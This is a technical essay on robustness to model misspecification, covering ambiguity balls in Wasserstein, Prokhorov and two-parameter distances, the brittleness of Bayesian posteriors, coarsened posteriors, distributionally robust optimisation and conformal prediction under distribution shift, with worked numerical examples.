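Suppose that under the model the buyer's value is always 1, and the seller wants the price with the highest guaranteed revenue over a ball of radius 0.02 around the model. That price depends on which distance defines the ball.

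| Distance | Best price | Guaranteed revenue |
|---|---|---|
| W∞ | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Total variation | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Prokhorov | 0.98 | 0.960 |
| Wasserstein | 0.859 | 0.737 |

The Wasserstein ball includes a case where 14% of buyers have values 0.14 lower than in the model, just below the price of 0.859. The guarantee of 0.737 equals (1 − √0.02)², so for this model the uniform discount is the best the seller can do. If she is sure that every value is within 0.02 of the model, she needs a discount of only 2% instead of 14%.

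In return, the Wasserstein guarantee doesn't require values to have an upper limit or even a finite average. Suppose a buyer's value is at least t with probability 1/t, for every t of at least 1. Every price from 1 upwards then earns an expected revenue of exactly 1, and the average value is infinite. If every value moves by at most 0.0001, the best expected revenue changes by at most 0.0201. For the records with the stray 1,000s, the inequality guarantees almost nothing, because the Wasserstein distance to the truth is about 10, as large as the revenue predicted from the records. A weak guarantee is appropriate here, because a small discount on a price of 1,000 would not produce a sale.

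The discount also simplifies learning from samples. The seller can compute the best mechanism for the sampled values with a linear programme and then lower all its prices by the same percentage. Even if the original mechanism is badly overfitted, the discounted one is nearly optimal for the true distribution when the sample is close to it in Wasserstein distance. To know how large a sample this takes, she needs a limit on the tails, such as a finite higher moment. The guarantee also holds within restricted classes of mechanisms, such as separate prices or a single bundle, because a discounted mechanism stays in its class.

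Hart and Nisan's result covers a single buyer. For several bidders, the random grid still gives a guarantee, but only for bounded values and nearly truthful mechanisms.

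## From 2013: close models, distant posteriors

The guarantees so far concern averages over outcomes nobody has seen yet. A shopkeeper who has seen her records may want to know which of several hypotheses they support. In Bayesian updating, she starts with a prior, the probability she gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. To get the posterior, she multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and divides by the total probability of the data under all the hypotheses.

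Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, begin with a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin at random and it lands heads ten times in a row. The probability that it is the trick coin is

(1/102) / (1/102 + (101/102) × 2⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.91.

Small errors in the model barely change the answer here. If the supposedly fair coins land heads with probability 0.49, the correct answer is 0.925. Someone who assumes that they are fair and that the bag holds 100 coins gets 0.912. The rest of the paper explains how this stability disappears when outcomes are continuous and recorded finely enough.

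### A gap around the observation

Suppose two hypotheses each have prior probability 1/2, and both predict that a quantity X is uniform between 0 and 1. X is measured as 0.500, meaning it lies between 0.4995 and 0.5005. Both hypotheses give this event probability 0.001, so each still has posterior probability 1/2.

We now change the first hypothesis slightly by moving all the mass between 0.495 and 0.505 to the nearer end of that interval. The total variation distance between the old and new predictions is 0.01. The Prokhorov distance is 1/300, because the mass within 1/300 of an end moves no farther than that, and the rest of the interval has probability 0.01 − 2/300 = 1/300. But the first hypothesis now gives the observation probability 0, so the posterior of the second rises from 0.5 to 1. If we make the gap in the second hypothesis instead, its posterior falls to 0. With X recorded to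 six decimals, a gap 0.000002 wide would have the same effect.

The trouble comes from dividing by the probability of the data. Let P and Q be two joint distributions of hypothesis and data that lie within total variation δ of each other. Let B be the observed event, A a hypothesis, Aᶜ its negation, and q the posterior of A under Q. Since (1 − q)Q(A and B) = q Q(Aᶜ and B),

P(A | B) − q = [(1 − q)(P(A and B) − Q(A and B)) − q(P(Aᶜ and B) − Q(Aᶜ and B))] / P(B).

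Both differences in the bracket are at most δ in size, so the posterior changes by at most δ/P(B). In the coin example, ten heads have probability 0.0108, so a model error of 0.001 can shift the posterior by at most 0.093. In the gap example, P(B) is 0.001 and δ is 0.005, because the change affects only one of two equally likely hypotheses. The bound is then 5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

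With the Prokhorov distance, mass can also cross the edges of B. If X has a density of at most 1 and B is an interval, this adds at most 2ε to the ε of mass that can move anywhere, and the bound becomes 3ε/P(B). Either way, a small radius protects the posterior only if the probability of the observed event is much larger than the radius.

### The general theorem

Owhadi and colleagues consider a model in which each value of a parameter θ gives a distribution for a single record, with a prior on θ. They want to estimate a quantity that depends on the distribution, such as its mean. They replace each distribution in the model with one within α of it, in total variation or Prokhorov distance, and ask how far the posterior estimate can move when the records are known to within δ.

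The main assumption is that the largest probability any distribution in the model gives to any ball of radius δ goes to 0 as δ does. The theorem also requires some mild technical conditions on the spaces involved. Under these assumptions, for every α > 0, there is a resolution such that for all finer data, the posterior estimates over the neighbourhood cover the whole range that the prior allowed, regardless of the number of records or their values.

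Owhadi and colleagues note that most parametric models meet the assumption. If all the densities are at most 1, a ball of radius δ on the real line has probability at most 2δ, so for α = 0.01 any δ below 0.005 is small enough. That is roughly the precision of data recorded to two decimals. Coin flips do not meet the assumption, because a ball around "heads" has probability 1/2 however small its radius. Neither does a family of normal distributions whose standard deviation can be arbitrarily small.

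The proof uses the same gap. It raises the estimate by leaving unchanged the distributions for which the quantity is close to its largest value and removing the mass within δ of one record from every other distribution. Each altered distribution changes by less than α, but the data become impossible under it, so only the unchanged distributions remain after updating. Because one impossible record rules out a distribution, the required resolution does not depend on the number of records.

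Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, attributes the result to how it measures closeness. Total variation averages the difference between two densities over all possible data, so a large difference confined to a tiny region hardly counts, even if the actual observation falls there. Sprungk obtains stability by requiring the likelihoods to be close at every possible data value, averaging only over the hypotheses. By this measure the gap is a large change, because the first hypothesis's density at 0.5 falls from 1 to 0. But this requirement is much stronger than closeness in total variation, and a model that differs from the truth by rounding cannot meet it, because a rounded distribution has no density.

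### Finite outcomes and limited precision

One reply is that the problem should not arise in practice, because no one records data with infinite precision. Limited precision does remove the gap's effect. If X is known only to lie between 0.45 and 0.55, both hypotheses give this event probability 0.1 with or without the gap, so the posterior stays at 0.5.

The protection weakens as records accumulate. Suppose the recorded values fall into ten cells and the second hypothesis gives each cell probability 0.1. The first hypothesis should do the same, but a modelling error makes it give one cell 0.09 and another 0.11. The total variation distance is again 0.01. If the records are spread evenly over the cells, n records multiply the odds on the first hypothesis by (0.9 × 1.1)^(n/10) = 0.99^(n/10).

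| Number of records | Posterior of the second hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.525 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.99996 |

This can happen without anyone knowing the data in advance. The probability of the exact sequence of records shrinks exponentially with n and soon falls far below any fixed radius. Owhadi and colleagues likewise warn that keeping the resolution fixed while n grows does not prevent brittleness.

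A prior that says more about the distribution can help. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), the same three authors estimate the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 and specify a prior only for its first k moments, the averages of X, X², and so on up to Xᵏ. Many different priors on distributions agree with such a specification. With fine enough data, the posterior means they give range from 0 to 1, however large k is. But the resolution needed depends heavily on k. For one record known to within δ, and a uniform prior on the moments, the largest posterior mean is at least

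1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)),

where e is about 2.718. For this bound to reach 0.9, δ must be about one millionth with one moment and about 10⁻²³ with five. This is only a lower bound, so brittleness could set in at a coarser resolution, but it suggests that at any realistic precision enough moments will tame it.

### Conditioning on being near the data

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, keep the model but change the event they condition on. They suppose that the model generated ideal data, which small errors then turned into the observed data. Ordinary updating conditions on the ideal data being equal to the observed data. Miller and Dunson condition only on the empirical distributions of the two datasets being within some distance r of each other, and call the result a coarsened posterior.

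In the gap example, we could condition on X being within 0.05 of 0.500, which has probability 0.1 under both hypotheses and leaves the posterior at 0.5. If an error moved 0.01 of the first hypothesis's mass from this interval to far away, the posterior of the second would be 0.1/0.19 = 0.526. Coarsening keeps the posterior close to 0.5 because it makes the event ten times as probable as the error.

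Their first example tests whether a coin is fair against the alternative that its probability of heads is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with prior 1/2 on each hypothesis. Suppose the coin is fair, but slight faults in the experiment make 51% of the records heads. The ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair is 0.915 after 10,000 flips and about 0.0000005 after 100,000, although the fault is no larger.

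For the coarsened version, Miller and Dunson measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because the size of the error is seldom known, they give r an exponential prior with mean 1/α. The coarsened posterior is then approximately what one gets by raising the likelihood of the n records to the power

1/(1 + n/α).

The coarsened posterior in effect treats n records as nα/(n + α) records, a number that never exceeds α. Setting α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250 tolerates a shift of about 0.02 in the share of heads. With 100,000 flips and 51% heads, the coarsened posterior probability that the coin is fair is 0.956. With 56% heads, which is well outside the tolerance, it is 0.004.

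The method also helps in estimating how complex the data are. Miller and Dunson generated data from two skewed groups and fitted a model in which every group is normal. As the sample grew, the coarsened posterior settled on two groups, but the ordinary posterior favoured more and more, because several small normal groups fit a skewed group better than one large normal group does.

The errors that the coarsened posterior tolerates depend on the chosen distance. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020), which applies the method to very large samples of cell measurements, also makes this point. Miller and Dunson prove that, in the limit of many records, the coarsened posterior inherits the continuity of the distance. With the Prokhorov distance, it therefore tolerates both rounding and a few gross errors, provided that the prior gives positive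 probability to hypotheses closer than r and zero probability to those at exactly r. In their applications they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the power formula lets them avoid computing any distance.

The drawback is that the posterior stops narrowing. With a fixed r and unlimited data, the coarsened posterior is the prior restricted to the hypotheses within r of the distribution of the records. Suppose demand is uniform over an interval of length 1 with an unknown starting point. Shifting the interval by s, for small s, changes the distribution by s/2 in Prokhorov distance. With r = 0.01, every starting point within 0.02 of the true one remains possible however many records the shopkeeper collects, so she loses information if the records are accurate.

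### Errors fixed before the data arrive

Another objection is that the worst-case models are contrived, because the gap has to lie exactly where the observation later falls, which nobody could have known in advance. Owhadi and colleagues answer that worst cases always depend on the data when one checks how sensitive a given posterior is to the prior. Rejecting worst cases for that reason would mean rejecting such checks altogether.

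Owhadi and colleagues also consider the complaint that these models make the data absurdly improbable. Suppose we admit only distributions under which the probability of the data lies within a factor α of some reference value. Two likelihoods can then differ by a factor of at most α², so even odds can become at most α² to 1, which gives a posterior of 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10. At α = 1 the posterior is perfectly stable because no data can change it. If the limit instead applies to each record, a factor of 1.1 allows a posterior of 0.87 after ten records and 0.9999 after fifty. They conclude that there is a trade-off between learning and robustness.

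The objection still has some force, because a worst case need not be likely. If we fix the gap in advance, an observation from the original model falls in it only 1% of the time. More generally, when two joint distributions of hypothesis and data are within total variation δ, their posteriors differ in total variation by at most 2δ on average over the data. Conditioning divides by the probability of the data, and averaging multiplies by it again. For n independent records, however, the distance between the joint distributions can be up to n times as large as for one, so this protection weakens as n grows, as it did with the ten cells.

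The Prokhorov distance does not give even this much protection. Suppose a changed model rounds X to the nearest even multiple of a millionth under the first hypothesis and to the nearest odd multiple under the second. No value moves by more than a millionth, yet anyone who uses this model and reads X to six decimals becomes certain of one hypothesis, whatever the observation. If X is in fact uniform under both hypotheses, that certainty is wrong half the time. As with the earlier hint about the second period, the information is in decimals that barely affect the distance. Reading X to only two decimals brings the posterior back to almost exactly 0.5.

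### Small changes to the prior

In *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel (2014) adapt Hampel's test of robustness so that the error is not tailored to the data. They draw the data at random and ask whether, for all large samples, a small change in the prior changes the posteriors only a little.

For many priors, a small change in the prior can lead to a very different posterior. Suppose the shopkeeper gives probability 0.999 to average demand being 0.3 and 0.001 to its being 0.7, and the truth is 0.7. As her records accumulate, her posterior probability for 0.7 goes to 1. If she had rounded the 0.001 down to 0, that posterior probability would stay at 0 however many records she collected. The two priors differ by 0.001 in total variation, and by no more than that in Prokhorov distance.

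Owhadi and Scovel show that no single tolerance works for all priors whose posteriors eventually concentrate on the truth, because such a prior can give the neighbourhood of the truth arbitrarily little probability. If the parameter can be any real number, the same problem arises even for a single prior that gives every neighbourhood some probability. Its total probability is 1, so some neighbourhoods of any given size must get almost none, and the truth may lie in one of them.

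If the range is bounded and the shopkeeper wants posteriors to stay within ε of each other, the tolerated change in the prior must be less than 1/N, where N is the number of balls of radius 2ε needed to cover the range. For a parameter between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, N is 26 and the limit is about 0.04. Owhadi and Scovel infer that the most robust prior spreads its mass as evenly as possible. This helps only if the model contains the true distribution. Otherwise, if a tiny share of the prior is moved to the true distribution, the posterior will end up there with enough data, instead of at the nearest distribution in the model.

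Posteriors are robust in the limit of many records if changes to the prior are measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Rounding 0.001 down to 0 then no longer counts as a small change, because the divergence of the original prior from the rounded one is infinite. But Owhadi and Scovel point out that this result is hard to use in computation. Statisticians often approximate a posterior by simulation, and the guarantees for such methods are at best in total variation. If a forecaster uses each approximate posterior as the prior for the next update, small numerical errors are not guaranteed to stay small.

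### From beliefs to actions

A change in the posterior matters for a decision only if it changes what someone should do or how well the decision turns out. James Watson and Chris Holmes, in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2016), put a Kullback–Leibler ball around the distribution a decision-maker has arrived at and examine how each action's worst expected loss grows with the radius. The worst distribution for an action is the original with each outcome's probability multiplied by exp(λ × loss), where λ depends on the radius, and the total rescaled to 1.

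Suppose the shopkeeper's posterior gives a 5% chance that her supplier will fail. Failure would cost her 10, and a backup supplier costs 1. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.5, so she does not buy the backup. The backup becomes the better choice once the chance of failure exceeds 10%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a 10% chance from a 5% chance is about 0.021, so the backup has the smaller worst-case loss if the ball around her posterior has a larger radius than that. She can then judge whether her posterior could be that wrong. Because the ball surrounds the posterior, this check does not measure how much an earlier error in the prior or the likelihood has grown during updating.

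Stanca (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Choice*, defines robustness using the value of a decision problem, which is the highest expected utility that any available action achieves. A decision-maker's preferences are robust if, whenever a sequence of beliefs converges weakly to a belief P, the value under those beliefs converges to the value under P. They are strongly robust if nearly optimal actions along the sequence also converge to an optimal one.

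Stanca takes a counterexample from Joseph Kadane and David Chuang (1978). Someone guesses a number and loses the square of the error, so the best guess is the mean of their belief. Suppose the belief has mean 0 and variance 1, and 1/n of its mass is moved to n². For n = 100, the new belief is at Prokhorov distance about 0.01 from the old one, but the best guess moves from 0 to 100 and its expected loss rises from 1 to about 990,000.

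This cannot happen if the available actions form a compact set of bounded continuous functions of the unknown state. Compactness here means that, for any chosen accuracy, some finite set of actions approximates all the others to within that accuracy in every state. Under weak convergence, the expected utilities of the actions in the finite set converge, and those of the others converge to within the chosen accuracy. If there is only one optimal action, the preferences are also strongly robust.

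Stanca's result applies to the belief held when choosing, which may be a posterior or a joint distribution of hypothesis and data. With a joint distribution, the decision-maker chooses a strategy, which is a rule for responding to each possible observation. Suppose someone sees X and stakes an amount between −1 and 1 on the second hypothesis, winning the stake if it is true and losing it otherwise. In the original model, every strategy earns 0 on average. In the model with the gap, a bettor who sees 0.500 is certain of winning, but the best strategy earns only 0.01 on average because X rarely provides any information about which hypothesis is true. In the model with even and odd millionths, the best strategy earns 1 on average.

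As in the earlier bet placed after a hint, earning 1 requires a stake that changes with tiny differences in X. If the stake can change by at most K times the change in X, the strategies form a compact set and the value is continuous.

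## From 2021: separate allowances for small shifts and gross errors

The Prokhorov distance depends on the unit of measurement, because its one number, ε, is both a length and a probability.

This defect causes problems as soon as the shopkeeper tries to describe faults she knows about. Suppose her counts can be off by up to 5 units, and 2% of her records are worthless. If demand is measured in thousands, a Prokhorov ball that covers both faults needs a radius of 0.02, which also allows every count to be off by 20 units. If demand is measured in single units, the ball needs a radius of 5 to cover the miscounts. But the Prokhorov distance between two distributions is never more than 1, so that ball contains every distribution.

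It is simpler to state two numbers, one for small shifts and one for gross errors, than to rescale demand so that one radius fits both. She could rescale it by measuring in lots of 250 units, which turns five units into 0.02, but the lot size would then act as a second number.

### The two-parameter ball

The two-parameter ball around a model P has an allowance ε for distance and an allowance ρ for probability. It contains every distribution Q that can be coupled with P so that the two draws are more than ε apart with probability at most ρ. The general form of Strassen's theorem uses the same two allowances, and setting ρ = ε gives the ordinary Prokhorov ball.

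Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* that every distribution in the ball can be constructed from P by moving all the mass by at most ε, then moving a share of at most ρ anywhere. For any Q in the ball, the coupling of P and Q gives the two moves. The first moves the draws that travel at most ε and leaves the others where they are. The second sends the others, whose share is at most ρ, to their destinations. Conversely, any such pair of moves produces a distribution in the ball, because a draw can end up more than ε from its starting point only if it belongs to the share that could go anywhere.

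The ball becomes a total variation ball when ε = 0, which rules out the short moves, and a W∞ ball when ρ = 0, which rules out the long ones.

The same construction works for single draws. Z is drawn from P, and an error of size at most ε is added to it. Then, with probability at most ρ, an arbitrary value replaces the result. The error, the decision to replace and the replacement may all depend on Z. The replacements can therefore fall on exactly the records whose loss does the most damage, whereas in Huber's contamination model bad records replace good ones at random.

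Separate allowances also help with rare events. With a single Prokhorov radius, an ambiguous chance constraint has no solution when the radius exceeds the tolerated failure probability and demand has no upper limit. With two allowances, only ρ, the allowance for gross errors, has to stay below that probability. Suppose the shopkeeper tolerates running out on 5% of days, her counts can be off by 0.1 (100 units), and 1% of the records are worthless. Under the uniform model, she needs demand above x − 0.1 to have probability at most 0.04, so she orders 1.06. With a Prokhorov ball of radius 0.1, no order would be large enough.

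### The worst average and the worst quantile

Bennouna and Van Parys found an exact formula for the worst expected loss over the ball. Let ℓ^ε(z) be the largest loss at any possible outcome within ε of z. The worst expected loss is then

ρ × (largest possible loss) + (1 − ρ) × (average of ℓ^ε over the share 1 − ρ of P where it is highest).

To derive it, take any Q in the ball and a coupling of P and Q. Where the two draws are within ε of each other, the loss under Q is at most ℓ^ε at the draw from P. Elsewhere it is at most the largest possible loss. The worst case therefore replaces the full share ρ, starting with the draws where ℓ^ε is lowest, because replacing those raises the expected loss the most. Every other draw moves to the worst point within ε.

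Suppose Z is uniform between 0 and 1 and the loss is Z itself, with ε = 0.005 and ρ = 0.02. In the worst case, the lowest 2% of draws move to 1 and contribute 0.02 to the expected loss. The remaining draws, from 0.02 to 1, contribute 0.4998, and shifting them up adds 0.0049. The total is about 0.525, compared with 0.5 under the model. The earlier bound on the increase, Lε + Mρ, is 0.025, so it is nearly exact for this loss.

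For data, the calculation takes little more than sorting. With 100 records and ρ = 0.02, one computes ℓ^ε for each record and replaces the two smallest values with the largest possible loss. If the loss is convex in the decision for every outcome, the worst case is too, which makes optimising over decisions practical. The formula also covers the Prokhorov ball, as the case ρ = ε, for which Erdoğan and Iyengar had only an approximate method.

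Quantiles have an even simpler formula. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that the largest β-quantile over the ball is

(β + ρ)-quantile of P, plus ε.

This is the earlier upper bound for quantiles with separate allowances, and no smaller bound holds. Nature can get arbitrarily close to it by shifting the whole distribution up by ε and raising the mass just below the (β + ρ)-quantile. In the uniform example, the bound on the 0.9-quantile is 0.92 + 0.005 = 0.925. If ρ is at least 1 − β and outcomes have no upper limit, the worst-case quantile is infinite.

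| Ball around the uniform distribution | Worst average | Worst 0.9-quantile |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0, ρ = 0 (the model alone) | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| ε = 0.005, ρ = 0 (W∞) | 0.505 | 0.905 |
| ε = 0, ρ = 0.02 (total variation) | 0.520 | 0.920 |
| ε = 0.005, ρ = 0.02 | 0.525 | 0.925 |
| ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.02 (Prokhorov) | 0.539 | 0.940 |

### Two ways to treat a stray record

The formula treats outliers very differently from robust statistics. In the shopkeeper's example, the rounded records contain a stray 1,000 in every hundred, and her loss is capped at 3. For an order of 0.75, the true expected loss is 0.375 and the average loss over the records is 0.401. With ε = ρ = 0.01, the formula gives 0.446. It keeps the stray 1,000s in the calculation, and nature adds as many again in place of the records with the lowest loss, which are those close to the order.

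A robust statistician would instead limit the influence of the 1,000s. Bennouna and Van Parys reply that setting outliers aside is sound only under some assumption about the true distribution, such as normality or a bounded variance, and they make no such assumption.

Kuhn and colleagues link the two approaches by noting that optimising against the best distribution in an ambiguity set, instead of the worst, recovers many of the estimators of robust statistics. In the example, the best distribution in the ball replaces the 1,000s with harmless demands and gives an expected loss of 0.356. The true expected loss lies between 0.356 and 0.446, and the records cannot narrow this range. Bennouna and Van Parys prove that the possible true distributions are exactly those in the ball around the records, and that any estimate guaranteed never to understate the true loss must be at least as high as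 theirs.

### Adding sampling error

Neither allowance covers sampling error, which makes even clean records differ from the true distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the natural measure of sampling error because, if n independent draws come from P, the probability that their empirical distribution is close to another distribution Q shrinks like exp(−n × divergence of Q from P). The divergence of a coin with 60% heads from a fair coin is about 0.02, so the probability that 1,000 fair tosses give 60% heads is roughly exp(−20), apart from a factor that changes slowly with n.

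In 2021 Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn published a proof about estimating the expected loss of a decision fixed in advance, using clean data. If the estimate is the worst-case expected loss over a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius r, the probability that the true expected loss exceeds it shrinks like exp(−rn), where n is the sample size. No other continuous rule with this property gives lower estimates.

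Bennouna and Van Parys combine this ball with the two-parameter one by modelling how the observed data arise. The true distribution P′ produces a clean sample Q, whose divergence from P′ is probably at most r. Noise then moves each record by at most ε, and at most a share ρ of the records is corrupted. Their ambiguity set contains every P′ that could have produced the observed records in this way. The probability that the worst expected loss over this set understates the true loss for at least one decision is at most a constant times exp(−rn). The constant depends on the range of possible outcomes but not on the number of decisions. Any rule with the same guarantee is at least as cautious.

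One can compute the worst case in the same two steps, by finding the worst distribution in the two-parameter ball and then the worst one in a Kullback–Leibler ball around it. For small r, the second step adds about √(2r × variance of the loss) to the worst average. In the uniform example with r = 0.0005, the worst average rises from 0.525 to about 0.534. With this r and 10,000 records, exp(−rn) is 0.7%.

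If the distribution is corrupted before sampling, so that every record is drawn from the corrupted version, one has to account for sampling error first and corruption second. Bennouna and Van Parys also treat this case, but their guarantee for it holds only as the number of records goes to infinity, and only for each decision separately.

Several familiar methods are special cases. For example, suppose a linear model predicts y as θ·x, the loss is the absolute error, and each recorded x may be off by a vector of length at most ε. The worst such error adds ε times the length of θ to every loss. Guarding against noise in x is therefore the same as penalising large coefficients, as in ridge regularisation. The penalty does not protect against sampling error or worthless records.

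### The portfolio experiment

Bennouna and Van Parys tested the combined method on the problem of dividing money among 100 S&P 500 stocks, where the loss is the negative of the return over 30 trading days. They compared it with a Wasserstein ball, a Kullback–Leibler ball alone, and two classical rules that penalise the variance or the expected shortfall of the recorded losses.

Each of ten trials used 90 trading days of data to choose a portfolio and the following 60 days to test it. Every method had 2,000 candidate settings. It computed a portfolio for each setting from the first 72 of the 90 days, chose the setting with the highest return over the other 18, and then computed the final portfolio with that setting from all 90 days.

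| Method | Average return | Average of the worst 20% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined ball | +0.95% | −11.66% | 10.41% |
| Expected shortfall penalty | +0.15% | −11.53% | 9.53% |
| Wasserstein ball | −0.08% | −11.26% | 9.25% |
| Variance penalty | −0.77% | −12.57% | 9.56% |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | −1.09% | −14.02% | 10.40% |

The combined ball gave the highest return, and the Wasserstein ball carried slightly less risk. The evidence is weak. The trials began 30 trading days apart, so neighbouring test periods overlap, and all of them fall between May 2021 and December 2022. The lead of 0.8 percentage points is also small compared with a standard deviation of about 10.

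In a separate comparison on a single test period, Bennouna and Van Parys plotted return against risk for all 2,000 settings of each method. The combined ball reached better combinations of return and risk than the other methods, even when the risk measure was expected shortfall, which one of the classical rules targets directly. It also reached some of the worse combinations. Picking the best settings after seeing the test results favours the most flexible method, and the combined ball has three parameters to adjust.

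### Why the divergence needs smoothing

The 2021 guarantee for the Kullback–Leibler ball applies to a single decision fixed before the data arrive. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) showed in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the guarantee can fail completely when an optimiser uses the data to choose among many decisions, even if the loss is continuous in both the decision and the outcome.

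In a simplified version, outcomes z are uniform between −1 and 1, and decision k has loss sin(kz), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every decision has a true expected loss of 0, because the losses at z and −z cancel. But for any finite set of records, with probability one, some k makes sin(kz) close to −1 at every record. An optimiser who tries enough values of k finds it and expects a loss near −1.

A Kullback–Leibler ball of radius r lets nature give outcomes that are absent from the records a total probability of 1 − e^(−r). The worst expected loss is therefore about

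(1 − e^(−r)) × 1 + e^(−r) × (−1) = 1 − 2e^(−r).

With r = 0.1 this is −0.81, although the true value is 0. It stays negative for every r below log 2 (about 0.69). Liu and colleagues construct a loss for which, at every sample size and every r below log 2, the true cost of the chosen decision exceeds its worst case with probability one.

They fix this by letting the records move slightly. They define the smoothed divergence of a distribution P′ from P as the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from P of any distribution within Prokhorov distance ε of P′. With ε = 0.02, every record can reach the top of the wave once k is at least 158, because the waves are then less than 0.04 long. The worst case for those decisions is close to 1, so the optimiser avoids them. That leaves 157 decisions, and with enough records none of them looks much better than it is.

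For any ε above 0, the chance that the worst case over a smoothed ball of radius r understates the true cost of any decision is at most

(8/ε)^C × exp(−rn),

where C is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover all possible outcomes. Ordinary bounds for learning from data require a limit on how complicated the set of losses is. Here the losses can be as complicated as one likes, provided that the outcomes stay in a bounded region.

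This generality requires a large r. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.02, C is 50. Lowering the bound to 1% with 10,000 records then takes an r of about 0.03, and the worst average for the uniform example becomes 0.61, although averages of 10,000 records typically miss the true value of 0.5 by only about 0.003. With three quantities, C exceeds 200,000 and r exceeds 100, so the worst case is practically the worst outcome.

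A smaller ε gives a smaller ambiguity set, which shrinks to the plain Kullback–Leibler ball as ε goes to 0. So when the plain ball fails, no ε is best, because reducing ε makes the decision less cautious but weakens the bound. Liu and colleagues expect the worst case to be very sensitive to ε when the set of losses is complicated. In their setting the records are clean, so ε serves only to stop the optimiser from exploiting fine detail.

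### Prediction sets under shift

Conformal prediction puts a range around a forecast so that the range contains the truth with a chosen probability. Suppose the shopkeeper has a forecasting rule and data from 99 past days that she did not use to build it. She computes the forecast error on each of those days and finds the 90th smallest. If tomorrow resembles those days, tomorrow's error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error. If that past error is 0.08 and the forecast is 0.60, her range runs from 0.52 to 0.68. This works for any forecasting rule, though a poor rule gives a wide range.

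More generally, a score measures how badly a possible answer fits the input, and the prediction set contains every answer whose score is below the calibrated threshold. For an image classifier, a category's score can be the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives it.

The guarantee no longer holds if the data's distribution changes after calibration. Aolaritei and colleagues assume that the new distribution of inputs and answers lies in a ball around the old one with allowances ε and ρ. The threshold depends only on the scores, and a coupling of the two distributions also couples their scores. If the score changes by at most k times the change in its arguments, pairs within ε of each other have scores within kε. The new score distribution therefore lies in a ball around the old one with allowances kε and ρ, even when the inputs are images with many thousands of pixels.

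If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and the threshold stays at 0.9, a shift with ε = 0.005 and ρ = 0.02 could reduce coverage, the share of cases where the set contains the correct answer, from 90% to 87.5%. The quantile formula raises the threshold to 0.925, which restores 90% coverage. A finite sample needs a small further correction. With 1,000 calibration scores, the usual method takes the 901st smallest score, while the robust method takes the 922nd and adds ε.

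Both guarantees average over calibration samples, so coverage can fall below the target for a particular sample. With 99 calibration errors and no shift, the 90th smallest covers less than 90% of future errors for about 46% of samples. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) restates the two-parameter result and strengthens it to a guarantee that holds with high probability over the calibration sample. In the same example, using the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage for about 97% of samples.

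### Tests on images

Aolaritei and colleagues tried the method on three collections of images, aiming for 90% coverage each time. For two of them, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of ImageNet, they created a shift of known size by adding random noise between −u and u to every pixel and giving a share p of the test images a neighbouring label. The noise is a local perturbation and the wrong labels are a global one. They used three settings, from p = 0.01 with u = 0.25 to p = 0.05 with u = 1, and 30 random splits of the data for each.

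Standard conformal prediction lost more coverage as the shift grew. The two-parameter method and a method that uses a ball in χ² divergence both kept their coverage in every setting. Their prediction sets were similar in size on ImageNet, but the two-parameter sets were significantly smaller on MNIST. The radius of the χ² ball has no evident connection to noise or wrong labels, so Aolaritei and colleagues had to tune it separately for each setting.

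The two-parameter method had an advantage, since they knew the shift they had created and could set ρ = p. The other allowance should be ε = ku, where k limits how fast the score can change. Estimating k from the data gave far too large a value, because the score changes fastest where there are few images. They instead set k = 2 by hand for all the tests, and this was enough. With u = 1 the threshold then rises by 2, so the sets can include categories that the classifier considers about 7.4 times less probable than before.

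With k = 2, the theorem does not guarantee the coverage observed on these images. Random pixel noise is also a mild test, since its effects partly cancel. Noise designed to mislead the classifier could change the score much more without changing any pixel by more than u.

The third collection, iWildCam, has a naturally occurring shift. It contains photographs of animals from automatic cameras, and the test photographs come from cameras in new places, with different light, vegetation and species. Because nobody can know in advance how much of this change is local, Aolaritei and colleagues tried all combinations of ε from 0 to 2 and ρ from 0 to 0.02. Standard conformal prediction, at ε = ρ = 0, missed the target coverage. Many combinations reached it, some mainly through ε and others mainly through ρ. The smallest prediction sets that reached it contained about 7 of the 182 possible categories.

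This shows that the ball can describe a real shift, but not how to find the right allowances. Aolaritei and colleagues found the combinations with 90% coverage by using the correct labels of the test photographs, which someone who has just installed new cameras would not have.

### Planning a safe path

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses robust prediction sets to keep a vehicle from colliding with moving obstacles. The vehicle predicts where each obstacle will go, draws a region around each predicted position, and plans a path that stays clear of these regions. The score is the largest prediction error over all times and obstacles, after dividing each error by its typical size, so that one threshold works for all the regions.

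Calibration errors from old traffic become misleading when traffic changes. Rahaman and colleagues summarise current conditions by one observable number, the average sideways speed of the obstacles. They train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate the prediction errors typical at each speed. The robust threshold then only has to cover the gap between generated and real errors, which is smaller than the gap between old and new traffic.

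Four versions were tested in a simulated two-lane corridor with two obstacles, across ten increasingly unfamiliar environments. The diffusion model received data from only five of these environments. The target coverage was 90% for all versions.

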